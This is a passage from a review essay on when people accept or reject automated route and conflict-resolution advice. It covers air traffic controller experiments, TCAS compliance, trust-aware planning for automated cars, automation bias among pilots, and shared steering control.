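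A warehouse study by Sun and colleagues, which Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe, separates the causes better. Workers sometimes changed the recommended box size because the software lacked information and its recommendation was impossible to carry out. At other times, they changed a recommendation that would have worked but took more effort.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

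In simulations of air traffic control, the controller knows little that the software doesn't, because the researchers create all the traffic and give both the same information. In airspace between airports, controllers usually keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When the software predicts a conflict, meaning that two aircraft will come closer than this, it proposes a new heading, speed or altitude for one of them. The controller can accept this advisory or reject it and find another solution.

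Strategic conformance is how closely an automated solution matches the way the individual user would solve the problem. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes an experiment from a European project called MUFASA, which tested whether a closer match makes controllers more willing to accept advisories. Software could not reliably imitate a particular person, so the researchers used recordings instead:

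1. Sixteen controllers from Shannon, in Ireland, solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios.
2. The researchers spent two weeks picking out each person's solutions, along with different but workable ones from colleagues.
3. The same controllers then faced the same conflicts again. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the entry and exit points to disguise them.
4. In each scenario an "automation advisory" appeared, which was really a replay of the controller's own solution or a colleague's. The controller had 15 seconds to respond.

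Controllers accepted 75% of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'. Both differences were statistically significant. Afterwards, the controllers reported that they had not recognized the replays.

The controllers rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions and 111 of the 256 from colleagues. If about 64 of those 111 rejections had nothing to do with whose solution it was, the mismatch in style accounts for the other 47, or 42% of the total. This is a rough estimate, because some controllers may have changed their minds about the best solution between the two sessions.

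The instructions may have encouraged rejection. The researchers told controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and urged them to find solutions they preferred. The same instructions applied to both kinds of advisory, so they should not have affected the comparison, but they make the 25% figure hard to apply to real work. The controllers were also fairly junior, averaging 2.5 years' experience.

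Traffic affected acceptance about as much as style did. Controllers accepted 75% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57% in quieter ones. Westin suggests that time pressure may have kept them from fully checking the advice, in which case the higher acceptance rate would be a warning sign.

### Inconsistency, bias or a poor display?

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated why people would reject their own solutions. They studied 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

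Controllers may have rejected their own solutions because they are inconsistent. All 14 solved the same conflict four times by hand. Eleven used the same basic plan each time, steering the aircraft they moved first either always behind the other one or always in front of it. Far fewer repeated the details, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay copies the details as well as the plan, so a controller could easily reject one for turning the "wrong" aircraft. Inconsistency seems the most plausible explanation, although the researchers did not report whether the less consistent controllers rejected more of their own solutions.

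Another possibility is source bias, a tendency to judge the same advice differently depending on whether it seems to come from a person or a machine. Researchers gave five experienced controllers advisories attributed either to a controller or to automation. The controllers accepted 19 out of 20, so the experiment could hardly have detected a bias in their behaviour. On questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions about 7% higher for safety and 19% higher for similarity to their own than identical solutions attributed to automation. Two controllers also said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with.

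Every advisory in this experiment worked. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people rely less on an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes. Controllers might therefore be more biased, and more justifiably so, against software that had given them bad advisories before.

To test the third explanation, the nine trainees used two versions of a diagram around the selected aircraft. The simpler one showed the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed, and the fuller one showed the safe combinations of heading and speed. The trainees accepted the same share of advisories with both, 26 out of 36 overall. In questionnaires, they said the reasons for a solution were much easier to understand with the fuller diagram, although it was more cluttered. Neither version showed why the software had picked one safe solution over another, so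 the study was a weak test of whether better explanations reduce rejection.

The trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. Westin and colleagues present this as a replication of the MUFASA result, but a difference of two advisories could easily be chance.

### Personalized, average or optimized?

Replays can test an idea, but a working system would have to solve new conflicts. Westin, Borst and colleagues took a step toward this in a later project, MAHALO, described in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They tested 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden and got usable data from 32. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws design guidelines from the same trials, gives the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another. The controllers averaged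 21 years of experience in Italy and 17 in Sweden, much more than the MUFASA group.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they received three kinds of advisory for two of those conflicts. A personalized advisory followed the controller's own habits, and a group advisory came from a machine-learning model trained on many controllers' solutions. An optimized advisory was designed to keep the aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, regardless of controllers' preferences. The table shows the target separation for the optimized advisories and which advisories controllers agreed with more.

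| Trial | Separation in the optimized advisory (nautical miles) | Ratings of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 | Optimized above personalized and group |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 | No overall difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 | Personalized and optimized above group |
| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 | Personalized and group above optimized |

Personalization clearly outperformed optimization in only one of the four trials, and did worse in another. One reason may be that the personalized advisories were not very personal. The researchers had six solutions per person for each conflict, too few to train a machine-learning model, so they inferred each person's habits from patterns in the data. In Italy's conflict A, controllers who saw the least information rated the optimized advisory as closer to their own solution than the personalized advisory was.

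The distance between the aircraft explained more of the controllers' responses. They generally responded better to an optimized advisory when its separation was close to what they had chosen by hand. In Italy's conflict B, with the fullest explanation, controllers whose own separation was close to the advisory's changed the distance by a median of 0 nautical miles, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6.

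Controllers saw a line showing the new heading, the line with a diagram, or both with a written explanation that included the planned separation. More information did not raise acceptance overall. It seems to have helped controllers notice when an advisory differed from their own preferences, and those who noticed a difference often liked the advisory less. This is useful if the controller has a good reason for wanting more separation, but designers can't count on explanations to win people over.

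Westin and colleagues conclude that the study "demonstrated that personalization helps" make advice more acceptable. The results support the narrower claim that people prefer advisories with a separation close to the one they chose themselves, whichever method produced the advisory.

### Rejecting advice from a trusted tool

In a 2012 NASA simulation, controllers rejected more than half of the solutions they had asked for. *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, by Homola, Morey and colleagues, describes how five controllers handled traffic about 50% heavier than normal. The tool, which they could ask to solve a conflict at any time, displayed 258 solutions. They implemented 118 (46%) and rejected 140.

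Yet their average confidence in the tool was 5.5 out of 7, and they used it just as often in later sessions. Their rejections followed a practical pattern:

| Situation | Rejected |
|---|---|
| The aircraft to move could receive instructions by data link | 47% |
| The aircraft to move needed instructions by voice | 74% |
| The controller was responsible for the aircraft | 51% |
| Another controller was responsible for it | 75% |
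| The conflict would happen in the controller's own sector | 45% |
| The conflict would happen elsewhere | 67% |

Solutions that needed a voice instruction or a colleague's cooperation meant more work for the controller. Conflicts in another sector could wait for the next controller. A planner that counts only safety and flight efficiency would miss these factors, and a controller who rejects its solution may be choosing one that is easier to carry out. These factors are close to private knowledge, although a designer could add many of them to the cost function.

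After a rejection, controllers most often tried moving the other aircraft. Homola and colleagues suggest that the controllers were sometimes "testing the waters", using the tool to see how a change would affect surrounding traffic. If so, a rejected solution could still have been useful. With only five controllers, one in each sector, the percentages partly reflect individual habits and local traffic.

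Newer tools do not necessarily propose a solution for each conflict. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) describes SMART, a US Federal Aviation Administration system that combines about 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather. Controllers keep the final decision, according to *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (WFTV, 2026).

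### When two pilots have to follow one plan

A personal style can be dangerous in the last seconds before a possible collision. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which instructs the crew to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. If both aircraft have it, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that, for example, one crew climbs while the other descends. Each instruction is safe only if the other crew does not do the opposite of what it was instructed to do.

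On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Moments later, the planes' onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

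The passenger crew had to choose between the controller's instructions and those from TCAS, which the controller did not know about. Pilots normally obey controllers, and the rules of the time were unclear about which instruction took priority, so a bias against machines is too simple an explanation. In a bulletin that month, EUROCONTROL (2002), the European air traffic organization, described another conflict of this kind. A busy controller told a Boeing 737 to descend, and seconds later the pilot of an ATR 72 flying towards it received a TCAS instruction to descend as well. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, now requires pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it.

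Many pilots still do not appear to follow the resolution advisories (RAs) issued by the collision avoidance system TCAS. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined radar records of 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, from a year of flights over central and western Europe. According to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA) about EUROCONTROL's findings, pilots followed 38% of the advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%.

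Some of these pilots may have been responding normally. In the standard model, a pilot has five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. At an eight-second check, it would be just short of the required rate. An aircraft that had been climbing at 1,500 feet per minute would only just be levelling off, and could look as if it were going the wrong way. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second scoring method that allows for reaction time and the aircraft's earlier motion. They still found that pilots often failed to correctly follow instructions to climb or descend, even when the advisory lasted longer.

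Correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, and incorrect ones reduced it. The researchers did not study why pilots failed to comply, and the radar data can't be used to tell whether the cause was distrust, confusion, a slow reaction or a conflicting instruction. Pilots may also have relied on private knowledge, which can mislead them. The international pilots' association has warned, FlightGlobal reports, that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on the TCAS display. A pilot with a clear view of the wrong aircraft could therefore reject a correct instruction.

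### What can personalization fix?

Personalization works best when people reject routes because of differences in style, provided they have a consistent style to copy. The Swedish controllers were consistent about their basic plan but not its details, so a system that copied every detail would sometimes repeat a choice they no longer wanted. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust one setting, such as the separation distance, while the software optimizes the rest.

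This can add little distance to a route. Suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on, and one swings out to the side and back over 80 nautical miles. Passing 5 miles apart adds about 0.6 miles to its route, and passing 10 miles apart adds about 2.5. A controller who prefers the wider gap adds four times as much distance, but that is still only 3% of the stretch, and the extra room may be worth it. Copying the Shanghai couriers would probably add far more distance, because a planner that learned to favour nearby stops would also learn to double back.

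Private knowledge is harder to handle because a planner may copy the behaviour without learning the reason for it. Ghosh, Mahes and colleagues (2021) propose a model that uses drivers' past routes to learn the order in which they visit zones, and so includes some of their unwritten knowledge. The model could account for a regular problem, such as a street that school traffic always blocks, but not for a road that closed this morning. It may also learn bad habits along with good ones. *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) provides planned and actual stop orders from a logistics company in two countries. Researchers could use such records to check which deviations saved time. The Shanghai data could not show this for plans that drivers had actually received.

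Poor understanding may matter less when the software proposes what the user would have done. Cocchioni and colleagues go further and conclude that transparency is not required "as long as the system is doing the right thing". But a controller needs some way to tell whether the system is right, and a familiar solution can still be wrong. Cocchioni and colleagues also warn that software that imitates individuals could make the whole system less efficient, and they recommend that software explain any proposal that departs from a person's preferences.

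Personalization can reduce distrust too much. Westin warns that a system that matches its user can gain trust regardless of how well it performs. Personalization may also make teamwork harder, since a controller who takes over a sector has to understand what the previous one was doing. Westin thinks uniform behaviour may be better in cockpits, and Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes functions that prevent some alerts and have the autopilot fly the avoidance manoeuvre.

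In their 2015 paper, Westin and colleagues propose using personalization mainly to introduce a new system. The software would at first imitate the controller, then gradually shift towards better solutions as the controller's trust grew. None of these experiments tested the idea. It might overcome early resistance, but a controller who has learned to accept familiar advice may stop checking it just as the advice begins to change.

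## When do people take control, and when do they let a bad route stand?

Couriers and air traffic controllers can reject sound advice before anyone acts on it, but a driver in an automated car often has to decide whether to take over while the car is already approaching a pedestrian. Trust, how dangerous the situation looks, and the effort of doing something else all affect that decision. They also help explain why people sometimes accept a bad route they could have rejected.

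### Why measure trust in two ways?

People's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it, so researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording takeovers. For example, someone who trusts an automated car may still take over near a school because a mistake there would be terrible.

A questionnaire at the end of a trip doesn't measure how trust changes during the trip. In *Trust Dynamics in Human-AV (Automated Vehicle) Interaction*, Luo, Chu and Yang (2020) asked 16 people to ride as passengers in a simulated automated car. They moved a slider after each intersection to show how much they trusted the car, and filled in a questionnaire after each ride. The car failed to take its planned direction at 15% of intersections on some rides and 40% on others, and a message explained each failure.

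| What happened at the intersection | Average change on the slider |
|---|---|
| The car went the way it had planned | +3.31 |
| A traffic jam or road block stopped it | −0.91 |
| A sensor error stopped it | −11.35 |

One sensor error cancelled out the trust gained from more than three successful intersections. Even so, failures of all kinds lowered trust by only 6.37 on average. By a rough calculation, trust would keep growing as long as the car failed at fewer than about a third of intersections.

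Trust also fell further when the failure led to a longer detour, although the length of the detour was partly luck. Luo and colleagues suggest that blaming a sensor error on an external cause, such as harsh weather, may prevent a drastic loss of trust. That could mislead people, because they still need to watch the car in weather that makes its sensors fail. The passengers had no controls, so the study can't show whether a drop in trust would have led them to take over.

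People can also trust a planner less and still fail to fully correct its routes. In Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman's *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (2022), 247 people checked truck routes proposed by four software bots and could change them. The bots' routes ranged from 40% to 100% of the best possible score. People trusted the 40% bot less than the perfect one, but their final routes were still significantly worse with any imperfect bot than with the perfect one.

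Frame and colleagues suspect anchoring, which means staying too close to a starting value even after noticing that it is wrong. However, a perfect proposal needs no repairs, so people would do better with it even if they weren't biased. Nobody planned without a bot, so we can't tell whether the poor proposals did any harm. In the first two of the four tasks, the bot's accuracy explained less than 4% of the variation in people's scores, and in the last two it had no significant effect, so most people can't simply have been copying its proposals.

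### A planner that predicts takeovers

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues built trust into the planner itself. Their article, *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2022), considers a car that may meet a pedestrian crossing the road, a stopped truck in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. To find out how people react, they showed driving videos to 100 people online:

1. Participants rated their trust in automated vehicles from 1 to 7.
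2. They watched the car approach an incident and decided whether they would take over.
3. They saw the car handle the incident, or a human driver handle it if they had chosen to take over.
4. They answered four questions about their trust, which the researchers averaged into a new rating.
5. They repeated this for nine incidents, three of each kind.

The researchers then modelled trust as a "linear Gaussian" process. This means that the next value is a straight-line function of the current one plus random variation that follows a bell curve:

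next trust = α × current trust + β + random variation

The values of α and β depend on the incident, on whether the person took over and, in principle, on whether the car handled it. Trust can't be observed directly, so the model treats each questionnaire rating as a noisy measurement of it.

As an invented example, suppose a driver's trust is 4 and α is 0.9. If β is 0.7 when the driver watches the car stop for a pedestrian, average trust afterwards is 0.9 × 4 + 0.7 = 4.3. If β is 0.3 when the driver takes over, average trust afterwards is 3.9. The directions match the data, in which trust tended to rise when people left the car alone, and to stay the same or fall when they took over and so never saw whether the car would have handled the situation.

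Two more formulas turn trust into the chance of a takeover:

belief that the car will cope, b = S(κ × trust + λ)

chance of leaving the car alone = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number into one between 0 and 1, while κ and λ come from the data for each kind of incident. The researchers chose the rewards themselves:

| Outcome | Pedestrian | Stopped truck | Oncoming truck |
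|---|---|---|---|
| The car copes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The car fails | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| The driver takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An empty stretch of road earns 5. With κ = 0.8 and λ = −2, again invented, the example continues like this:

| Situation | Trust | Belief that the car will cope | Chance of a takeover at the next pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.0 | 0.77 | 44% |
| After watching the car stop | 4.3 | 0.81 | 33% |
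| After taking over | 3.9 | 0.75 | 49% |

The planner picks the route with the highest expected total reward. It can't observe the driver's trust directly, so it uses probabilities, an approach called a partially observable Markov decision process. If the car never fails, meeting a pedestrian scores 3 points when the driver leaves the car alone and 0 otherwise. In the example, the average score is 1.7 points at the start and 2.0 after one success, so meeting the pedestrian after trust has grown gives a higher expected reward.

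The planner's route passed the oncoming truck, then an empty stretch, the stopped truck and finally the pedestrian. A second planner, which assumed that drivers' beliefs never change, chose a route with the same kinds of incident but put the pedestrian first and the oncoming truck last.

The model that included trust fitted people's takeover choices better than one without it. This doesn't prove that a change in someone's trust changes their next decision, because wary people may report low trust and take over often throughout, which would also improve the fit. For ethical reasons, the videos included no crashes or near-crashes, so the study has no data on trust after a failure. Trust dropped sharply among Luo's passengers after sensor errors, which suggests that this is a serious gap.

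### What made drivers take over?

Sheng and colleagues then tested 22 people in a driving simulator that tilted and turned, 11 on each of the two routes. The car sounded an alarm and named each incident but did not ask the driver to take over. Drivers could take over whenever they liked, and some did, although the car could handle everything it met.

People in the experiment took over most often for the pedestrian, less often for the stopped truck, and never for the oncoming truck. This order matches how much the car had to do, since it had to stop and wait for the pedestrian, change lanes to pass the stopped truck, and just keep going past the oncoming one. But it also matches how much harm a mistake might do, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the car's motion from the effect of the danger around it. A better test would have the car brake early for one pedestrian and late for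 another, with everything else the same.

Drivers on real roads may react differently. They face real danger and usually get no alarm identifying the incident. They may also take over for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as wanting to leave at an earlier exit. To learn which movements worry people, researchers who count takeovers would need to record the reason for each one and what the car was doing just before.

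The published formula poorly predicts how drivers respond to the oncoming truck. With rewards of 1 and 0, it gives even a driver who is certain that the car will cope a 27% chance of taking over, which would mean about six of the 22 drivers. The formula uses the planner's rewards to represent what drivers care about, but drivers may not have thought that passing a truck in the next lane required a decision.

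People on the route chosen with trust in mind took over less often and earned significantly more points. Afterwards, they also generally gave more positive ratings of the car's reliability and how well the route suited them. The points alone are weak evidence, because the planner chose the route to maximize them and every takeover scores zero. The ratings are more informative, but each driver tried only one route.

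On one route, drivers' average trust rose as the car passed an oncoming truck and drove along an empty stretch, then fell at a stopped truck and again at a pedestrian. On the other route, it dropped sharply at the pedestrian and then slowly recovered. The car made no mistakes on either route. Difficult situations seem to lower trust even when the car handles them well, and the first route's easier start did not prevent this.

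### Should a planner try to raise trust?

The simulated car never failed, so drivers who trusted it more were also more accurate. A real car will sometimes fail, and the same rewards would then give poor guidance. If a car failed to handle one pedestrian in five safely, leaving it alone would still earn an average of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6 points, compared with zero for a takeover. The planner would choose a takeover only if the car failed with more than one pedestrian in four. A much larger penalty for failure would fix this particular problem.

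The route determines what evidence drivers see of the car's abilities. Seeing a car drive past an oncoming truck gives them very little evidence about whether it will stop for a pedestrian. If a planner starts with easy roads, drivers may come to trust the car in situations where they have never seen it tested.

The planner could instead aim to keep the driver's belief about the car's reliability close to the truth. If a driver thinks the car will cope with 81% of pedestrians and the true figure is 60%, the planner should try to lower that belief. It shouldn't do this by sending the car past more pedestrians, so a warning would usually be better than a different route. The planner can still choose roads that the driver finds comfortable, as long as it doesn't treat a lack of takeovers as proof of safety.

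Choosing a more comfortable route can also add distance. When Sheng and colleagues asked for the shortest route, the route with the highest trust on arrival, and an equal compromise between the two, they got three different routes. A driver may be happy to go further to avoid busy streets, but should know that this is why the route is longer.

Who plans the route can also depend on trust. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2017) defines "informed trust" as an accurate assessment of when to use autonomy, how much to use and when to intervene. The simulated robots treat a whole grid cell as blocked even if an obstacle fills only part of it, so they may take long detours. When the system estimates that the operator trusts a robot enough, it suggests that the operator use the robot's camera and set waypoints to guide it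 through a narrow gap. Operators therefore take control after gaining trust in the robot, whereas most systems are designed for people to take control after losing it. If the system overestimates the operator's trust, the robot could end up on a riskier route.

### Pilots and a suggested route through storms

People let bad routes stand for reasons besides trust. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four flights that had run into bad weather. Ten pilots sketched new routes themselves, while the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten got a suggested route from the computer as soon as the problem appeared.

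The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was set up so that the computer would suggest a bad route. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, and its default suggestion ran east between two severe thunderstorms that could merge. A western route was safer.

| Help from the computer | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|
| Calculations only | 1 of 10 |
| Routes on request | 3 of 10 |
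| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 |

Layton and colleagues conclude that the design induced 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. That overstates the effect, since one pilot in ten chose the same route without any suggestion. The groups were also so small that the difference between one pilot and four could easily be due to chance.

Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out routes on both sides of the storms, compared with five of those who sketched, so they were not accepting the suggestion blindly. But several drew a western route, rejected it because part of it had moderate turbulence, and then returned to the suggested eastern one without asking whether the storms might move. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. These pilots seem to have settled on the suggestion because it was the option left on the screen.

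The first flight shows how sketching could prompt people to think about uncertainty. Pilots who sketched had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in and saw how close one leg came to the storm. Six of the ten left more room in case the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it suggested, which passed closer to the storm, mostly after checking it on the national map. Both routes were acceptable on this flight, but only the pilots who sketched had clearly considered the risk of a wrong forecast.

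Sketching also had drawbacks. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who sketched went south into headwinds, on a route that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Only one of the other 20 pilots did the same. On the flight to San Antonio, one pilot sketched a route around the whole storm that used 24% more fuel than the western route. Layton and colleagues describe terms such as "overreliance" as "rather shallow labels" because the terms don't explain how a display leads people to consider one thing and overlook another.

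### A wrong prediction in an emergency

Chen and Pritchett tested a planner for emergencies in which a pilot may have to plan a complete path to the runway in a damaged aircraft. Pritchett (2001), in *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures*, reports that 12 airline pilots each flew six emergencies on a desktop simulator. They planned for 15 minutes before taking the controls. They sometimes had only paper charts, and at other times had a planner that predicted where their own plan would take them, or the same planner with a suggested plan already loaded.

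Pilots failed to settle onto the approach in 6 of the 72 runs, and they were trying to follow the planner in only one of those. But when the planner made them enter everything themselves, their workload was higher on every rating than with the charts, and they took longer to land. They strongly preferred the version with a suggestion. People are less likely to override a plan when they would have to build a new one through a clumsy keyboard during an emergency.

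The right plan also depends on the emergency. Pilots exceeded the speed limits for the wing flaps more often when there was a fire or a sick passenger on board than when the aircraft was damaged. *Development and evaluation of a cockpit decision-aid for emergency trajectory generation* (2001), the journal version, concludes that suggested paths must account for this context. A pilot with a fire on board may have a good reason to reject a gentle descent that would suit a damaged aircraft.

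Each pilot then flew one more emergency, in which the aircraft could not turn left as well as usual. The planner had the two directions reversed. Eight pilots had some version of the planner, and four of them followed its path. Three of those four overshot the radio beam that lines an aircraft up with the runway, compared with two of the other eight pilots, who ignored the planner or had only charts. Following the planner and overshooting added an average of about three minutes and 12 nautical miles to the flight.

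Pritchett describes this as over-reliance. However, the planner had modelled the aircraft correctly in the earlier runs, and pilots planned before they could feel how the damaged aircraft handled. Following the planner was therefore reasonable, at least until the aircraft no longer turned as predicted. Half of the pilots who had the planner did not follow it, but with so few pilots it is hard to say why.

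A separate experiment in the same report gave pilots better evidence of a mistake. Twelve Army helicopter pilots used a new warning display in a simulator. In the final run, engine 1 was failing, but the display showed a fault in engine 2 and an instruction to shut it down. The other instruments contradicted this. Four pilots shut down the good engine and crashed, and three others began to follow the display but stopped. Five relied on the other instruments and handled the failure correctly. All 12 had dealt with a similar failure properly earlier in the session.

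### Following a robot through smoke

In the best-known experiment of this kind, a robot led each of 26 participants to a room, navigating badly on the way for half of them (Robinette et al., 2016, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*). Minutes later, artificial smoke filled the hallway and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door participants had entered through, and all 26 followed it.

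In small follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

Participants in the main experiment may have had reasons to follow the robot. A robot that appears in a smoky hallway looks like part of the building's safety equipment, and it might have information about where the fire is. Some people may also have suspected that the emergency was staged. Yet seeing the robot navigate badly should have made people at least a little more doubtful, and it made no difference to how many followed. The dark room is stronger evidence of bias because people could see that the advice looked wrong.

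### Which results show bias?

Accepting one bad route is not enough to show automation bias. Suppose a planner finds a good route on 90 trips out of 100, and a person working alone does so on 80. Someone who always accepts the planner's route will have 10 bad trips instead of 20. An experiment that tests only one of those 10 trips would make a sensible policy look careless. The case for bias is stronger if people could have recognized the mistake in the time they had, and if they did worse with the advice than they would have without it.

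| Experiment | Could people have spotted the mistake? | How people did without the bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues: storms | Yes, the weather maps showed the storms | 1 of 10 chose the poor route unaided, against 4 of 10 with the automatic suggestion |
| Pritchett: path to the runway | Perhaps not until the aircraft began to turn | 2 of 8 overshot, against 3 of 4 who followed the planner |
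| Pritchett: engine warning | Yes, from the other instruments | All 12 handled a similar failure correctly earlier |
| Robinette and colleagues: smoke | Partly, since half had seen the robot navigate badly | No comparison without the robot |

The engine warning gives the clearest evidence of bias, although it didn't involve a route. The pilots had the right information and knew how to use it. Their trust in the display was still understandable, because it had correctly warned them in the previous run of a danger that their own instruments could not show. The storm experiment better explains how a suggestion can change someone's thinking, but it is weaker evidence that a suggestion changes the final choice. Following the path to the runway could well have been reasonable reliance on a tool that had worked before.

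Johnson, Kuchar and colleagues (2002) found in *Interaction of automation and time pressure in a route replanning task* that people were reluctant to change a highly automated suggestion even when they could still have improved it a good deal. Accepting a decent route is sensible when a person has 20 seconds to act, because they may not finish a better one, but with two minutes the same reluctance looks more like bias.

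Participants with partial automation made more routing errors than those with full automation or none. Their automation dealt only with hazards, or only with fuel and arrival time, and they had to handle the rest themselves. Someone in a hurry may mistake a half-finished route for a complete one and not check the part the computer left to them.

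## What happens when a person corrects a robot while it is moving?

A driver who takes over an automated car has to do all the driving. In shared control, the machine instead combines commands from a person and a planner while it moves, as powered wheelchairs, robot arms and lane-keeping systems often do. This lets people correct a machine without taking over completely, but the combined command may be one that neither the person nor the planner would have chosen. Some robots also learn from corrections, so one push can change routes that the person never sees.

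### When two safe commands cause a collision

The simplest way to combine commands is linear blending:

executed command = (1 − a) × person's command + a × planner's command

The person has full control when a is 0, and the planner has full control when a is 1. Many systems raise the value of a as their estimate of what the person wants becomes more certain.

Suppose a wheelchair is heading straight for a pillar. The person steers 15 degrees left and the planner steers 15 degrees right, and either turn would miss the pillar. With a at 0.5, the two commands cancel out and the chair hits the pillar. If the chair has to turn at least 10 degrees to get past, any value of a between about 0.17 and 0.83 causes a collision. A system that gradually raised a from 0 to 1 would pass through all of those values.

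Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, attributes the problem to blending only one future path for the person with one for the planner. This doesn't account for the possibility that the planner rated the left turn almost as highly as the right. His alternative considers several paths for the person, the robot and the obstacles, and picks the most probable combination, much like his planner for the dining hall. Suppose the planner gives the right turn a probability of 0.55 and the left 0.45, while the joystick input suggests a 0.9 probability that the person wants to go left. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.405 for both going left and 0.055 for both going right, so the chair turns left.

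Trautman proves that this method makes the best trade-off between safety, efficiency and agreement with the person. However, the proof depends on a good model of the person and the surroundings, and his examples are thought experiments, not user trials.

Designers can also keep blending and add a collision guard, which ignores unsafe commands from the person. The guard protects a distracted operator, but it can also block one who has information the planner lacks. In one of Trautman's examples, an operator hears that an elevator is coming and knows that the crowd waiting for it will soon clear the way. The operator tells the robot to go straight ahead, but the guard ignores the command because people are still in the way. The robot swerves to the edge of the hallway and gets caught beside the crowd.

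### Sharing a steering wheel

Switching control gives either the person or the planner full control at any moment. This would prevent the collision with the pillar, because both commands were safe. But Trautman points out that a startled driver who grabs the wheel would immediately get full control, and a sudden jerk of the wheel could be disastrous on a highway. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) tested a gentler handover, in which forces on the steering wheel guide the driver as control passes from the car. Drivers' steering force varied significantly less than in the baseline handover.

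In some cars, a motor continuously guides the steering wheel towards the planned path, and the driver can follow it or resist. In the simulator described in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), the guidance never exceeds 5 newton-metres, so a driver can always overpower it. The motor's and driver's forces still add up, much as in blending, but the driver can feel when they conflict and respond.

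In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), strong steering guidance reduced the force that drivers applied but increased how far they turned the wheel. Both were relatively low when the guidance weakened as the driver's grip tightened. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) found that guidance based on the driver's muscle activity lowered workload and the risk of leaving the lane, compared with fixed guidance or none. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel. This helps when the guidance is right, but a driver with a loose grip may be slow to resist a mistake.

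Drivers and steering assistance can disagree because the driver has missed a hazard or because the two would handle the same situation differently. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) simulated both kinds of conflict. When a tense driver missed something the car had detected, the car strayed up to 0.64 metres from its intended position, compared with 0.25 metres when there was no conflict. Disagreements about how to do the task produced the smallest errors of the three cases. Because the drivers were mathematical models, the study can't show how annoying real people would find the disagreements.

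A lane-keeping system also has to let drivers change lanes on purpose. The system in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) compares the forces on the wheel with the car's sideways motion to estimate whether the driver and the system are working together. If they aren't, the system can switch to following the driver's chosen lane. In a simulator study, this allowed smooth lane changes and significantly improved lane keeping. But the forces alone don't show whether the driver has checked the blind spot, so a system that gives way to every firm turn of the wheel would also give way to a driver about to hit another car.

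### Better performance, less control

A robot can also infer the person's goal and help them reach it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of doing this with a robot arm. The blending method predicted a single goal and added more help as the prediction became more certain. The "policy" method chose movements that were useful on average across all possible goals. For example, if two cups stand on the left of a table, the arm can start moving left before it is clear which cup the user wants.

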